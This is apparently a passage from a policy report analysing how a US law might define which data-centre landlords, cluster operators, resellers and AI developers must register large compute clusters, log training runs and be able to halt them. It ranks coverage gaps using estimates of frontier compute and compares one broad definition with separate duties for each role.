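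The building definition works fairly well for Amazon, Google, Meta and SpaceX, which appear to run both the buildings and the machines. It works less well at Abilene, where Crusoe can cut the power but cannot identify a training run. Arrangements where different companies control the building and the machines will probably become more common. At a planned Stargate campus in New Mexico, a company linked to Blue Owl is the developer and Oracle is the main tenant, according to Kiến Thức's *Siêu dự án AI Stargate 500 tỷ USD mắc kẹt*. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects that the site will hold the equivalent of about 5.1 million H100s by late 2028, five times as many as Abilene. Kiến Thức also reported that Oracle had warned of delays over power supply and permits, so the 2028 date is doubtful.

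The chip definition misses almost no training because it covers almost everyone. It would include the owner of a single graphics card, as well as the financing company that holds Google's chips for Anthropic and may have no engineers. The table shows only missed training, not this excess coverage. Even this definition only partly covers Covenant-72B, because each participant could log and stop only its own machines, and the others could have carried on.

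The size definition rightly excludes Covenant-72B, whose 20 simultaneous participants had a combined speed of about 8 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, less than 1 per cent of the threshold. Alibaba's status is uncertain because no reliable public figure establishes whether its training clusters pass the threshold.

The size definition might also not reliably cover smaller sites. The Indian Express reported that Anthropic had become open to data centres as small as 50 megawatts. Epoch AI puts a site's total power at 20 to 50 per cent above what its computers can use, so a 50-megawatt site would have 33 to 42 megawatts for computing. By the same data, a site using Abilene's chips would need about 40 megawatts for computing to reach the threshold. A 50-megawatt site could therefore fall above or below the threshold depending on its cooling, unless the law counted it together with other sites working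 on the same run.

The list leaves out xAI, even though Colossus II is now the largest AI data centre in Epoch AI's data, with the equivalent of 1.475 million H100s. At the end of 2025 xAI used less computing than the other four American developers in the table, and a regulator ranking companies by the chips they owned could reasonably have left it out. The list would also leave out many of Anthropic's other suppliers. The Indian Express reported the value of six of Anthropic's contracts, with Google, SpaceX, Amazon, Fluidstack, Microsoft and Lambda. These total $488 billion, about 43 per cent of it with companies that are not on the list, although either side can end the SpaceX contracts early.

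### Ranking the gaps

The next table ranks the gaps by how much computing power each leaves uncovered. The figures count all uses of the chips, because companies do not publish how much they devote to training. The first figure is for December 2025, and the others are for 2026.

| Rank | What escapes | Under which definition | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Developers' own clusters | Sells computing | About 3.2 million |
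| 2 | Operators that a regulator did not name | On the regulator's list | At least 1.75 million |
| 3 | Clusters whose landlord does not run them | Controls the building | At least 1 million |
| 4 | Chips that a developer owns or leases in someone else's building | Sells computing | Unknown, probably small |
| 5 | Decentralised runs | All except owning or operating chips | About 400 |

The first figure adds Epoch AI's estimates for Google DeepMind, Meta's AI lab and xAI. The second counts only the two Colossus sites, and the third counts only Abilene, where the landlord could still cut the power. The second figure includes Colossus II, which also belongs in the first because it is xAI's own cluster, so the figures cannot be added together.

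Developers' own clusters probably still hold the largest share of frontier compute. Even the low ends of Epoch AI's ranges for the three labs add up to about 2.2 million H100-equivalents, and Meta's Prometheus site alone now has 770,000. But rented compute may be growing faster. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimates that compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. If Google and Meta are expanding their labs more slowly, the share in developers' own clusters will have fallen.

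The order of the second and third gaps is less certain. Neoclouds such as CoreWeave are missing from the regulator's list and often rent their buildings, so their chips belong in both rows. Nobody publishes a full count of how many of those chips serve frontier developers.

The fourth gap could grow quickly. TeraWulf is due to deliver the 401 megawatts in Kentucky in 2027 and 2028, which would support about half a million H100-equivalents at Abilene's ratio of computing to electricity. If Anthropic owns or leases the chips and runs them itself, nobody at the site will be selling computing. If a contractor runs them and charges for each hour of use, the for-hire definition might still apply.

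Two further gaps cannot be ranked. The first is foreign training. Epoch AI's estimates of developers' compute cover five companies, all American, so they include no comparable figure for Alibaba. The second is training that a developer splits among unrelated suppliers. OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 2.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, mostly from several cloud companies, and that total is a rough upper limit on this gap. The companies do not publish where each run took place, so the true figure could be as low as zero.

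Better data might change the other rankings too. In September 2026 Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimated that its records covered 44 per cent of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI's *Methodology* adds that a site's owner and user may be unclear from satellite images. Contracts are often no clearer. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) found that only 5.9 to 9.6 of the 15 gigawatts Anthropic had contracted by October were tied to specific sites. SpaceX's filing calls its two largest customers A and B, according to Business Today's *SpaceX’s AI business gets a major boost from Anthropic* (2026), and Bloomberg relied on an unnamed source to identify B as Anthropic. A regulator could get most of this information by requiring it, so the uncertainty is an argument for a simple register of large clusters.

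### One broad definition or separate duties

Congress could try to close all these gaps with one broad definition that covers anyone who owns, houses, operates or resells a cluster above the threshold, and give every covered company the same three duties. Or it could give each company a smaller duty based on what it controls. Landlords would report large tenants and their electricity use, cluster operators would log jobs and be able to halt them, resellers would identify their customers, and developers would declare their training runs.

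A site in Nueces County, Texas, is a useful test of the definitions because three companies have different roles there. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic just made a staggering $35 billion bet on Claude* (2026) reported, citing Reuters, that Hut 8 is developing the data centre and that Lambda, a neocloud, will use it to supply Anthropic with about 350 megawatts of capacity. At Abilene's ratio of compute to power, that is about 430,000 H100-equivalents.

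Under the broad definition, Hut 8 would report the cluster because it houses the machines, and Lambda would report it because it operates them. Anthropic might also report it if its engineers managed the software. If all three reported, an agency that added up the reports would count 1.3 million H100-equivalents, three times the actual number. It is just as likely that none of them would report. Hut 8 might assume that Lambda had reported, while Lambda left it to Anthropic, which knows what the run is for. The agency would then have no record of the site and no reason to ask about it.

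Executive Order 14110 had this weakness because the verbs it used to define who must report (acquire, develop or possess) could each apply to a different company at one site.

If each company had its own duty to report, Hut 8 would report megawatts, Lambda would report chips and hours of use, and Anthropic would report the operations in each run. Only Lambda's figure would count towards the total, and the agency could use the other two to check it. If Lambda failed to report, Hut 8's report would still list Lambda as a 350-megawatt tenant. All three companies might still fail to report, but none could claim that another company was responsible for its report.

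With a registration number, the assumption would be even harder to make. The agency would issue one to the company running the cluster, and the landlord and the developer would have to include it in their own reports. A landlord whose tenant could not supply a number would have to tell the agency.

The reports should also measure use directly. thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* quotes a *Wall Street Journal* account of the filing, which said Anthropic would pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft for computing "regardless of actual usage". Under such contracts, a customer's payments do not show whether it used the chips in a given month, so a reseller that sees only the invoices would be a poor source of usage figures.

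One drawback of separate duties is that companies may argue about which ones apply to them. At Colossus II, SpaceX is the landlord, the cloud operator and a developer, and its tenants include Anthropic and, according to Heffernan (2026), in *SpaceX*, Reflection AI. SpaceX would owe all the duties for its own training. For its tenants' training, it would owe the landlord's and operator's duties, and the tenants would declare their runs. This arrangement is complicated but workable, and it would avoid having several companies report the whole cluster.

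The operator is harder to identify when a developer places chips in someone else's building. Suppose Anthropic leased chips from a financing company, put them in TeraWulf's building and hired a contractor to maintain them. The contractor could call itself a repair service, and Anthropic could call itself a customer. The statute could define the operator as whoever can start and stop jobs. If it was unclear who could do that, the lessee, or the owner if the chips weren't leased, would have the operator's duties until the agency approved a different company. The financing company would only have to report which chips it owned, where they were and who was leasing them.

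The broad definition is shorter and harder for a company to escape by reorganising, since every role carries the same duty. This is an advantage for registration, which is a light requirement. It matters less for the duty to halt a run, because a company that does not control the machines cannot halt one, whatever the law calls it. A mixed law could use the broad definition to decide who must register, and set separate duties for everything else.

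### Keeping the definition up to date

Lawmakers can adjust coverage over time in four ways, each for a different kind of change: a replacement clause, a threshold the regulator can move, a power to name providers, or a date for reviewing the law.

A replacement clause is best for new kinds of supply, such as a coordinator that has no chips but decides which machines join a run. It is also slow, since the FCC took more than a decade to use CALEA's. A company may train several models before the agency finds that the clause covers it, even if the company could have foreseen that finding. Conversely, a loose reading of "replace" could cover every small company that rents out AI chips. Letting anyone petition the agency about a new service, and giving the agency six months to answer, would reduce the delay.

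A movable threshold deals with growth, but the regulator needs to choose carefully what the threshold tracks. In September 2024 the largest site in Epoch AI's data had the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, twice the threshold used in this section. Colossus II has almost 15 times as many. If the regulator raised the threshold in proportion to the largest site, it would be about 1.5 × 10²¹ operations per second, and the finished Colossus 1 would be exempt. Yet Colossus 1 could repeat a run the size of Grok 4's in about 35 days at 30 per cent utilisation. A threshold based on the time needed for a run of a given size would avoid this mistake, though the regulator would still have to choose the run size.

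A threshold that is never raised causes the opposite error, covering too many sites. The 99 sites that Epoch AI lists average about 159 megawatts for computing, about four times the power Abilene's chips need to reach 10²⁰ operations per second. Most major new AI sites may soon exceed that threshold, including many that only run models for users and do no training.

The power to name providers is the quickest way to respond when one company's position changes, as SpaceX's did in 2026. It also tells the company exactly when its duty begins. A compute law could borrow the structure of the European Union's Digital Markets Act of 2022, which regulates large online platforms and combines naming with a size test. Companies above the size thresholds must notify the European Commission, which can also name a company below them after an investigation and must review its list at least every three years.

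Naming companies is more open to abuse than a general rule, because officials could burden a company they disliked or leave out one with political connections. Published reasons and a right of appeal would help with this. A regulator can also name only the companies it knows about, and a register of large clusters would help with that.

A review date is useful for changes that the regulator has no power to address, such as training methods that make cluster size a poor guide. It should not end the law automatically, because a compute mandate with an expiry date could lapse as Section 702 did, perhaps while a large run was under way. Since a review with no consequence is easy to ignore, Congress could require the agency to publish a report every two years listing its proposed changes and the runs it knew of that no covered provider had recorded.

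Wrongly leaving a company out is harder to repair than wrongly including one. If the mandate does not cover a cluster when a training run begins, nobody will have installed the required tools, and the record of the run may be lost for good. If the mandate covers a small neocloud by mistake, the agency can exempt it the following year, although the company will not get its money back and will have run an unnecessary shutdown tool in the meantime. That tool is one more system that intruders could attack, whereas registration takes little work, so wrongly requiring it does little harm. A regulator unsure about a site could therefore require it to register at once and wait for better evidence before ordering the shutdown tool.
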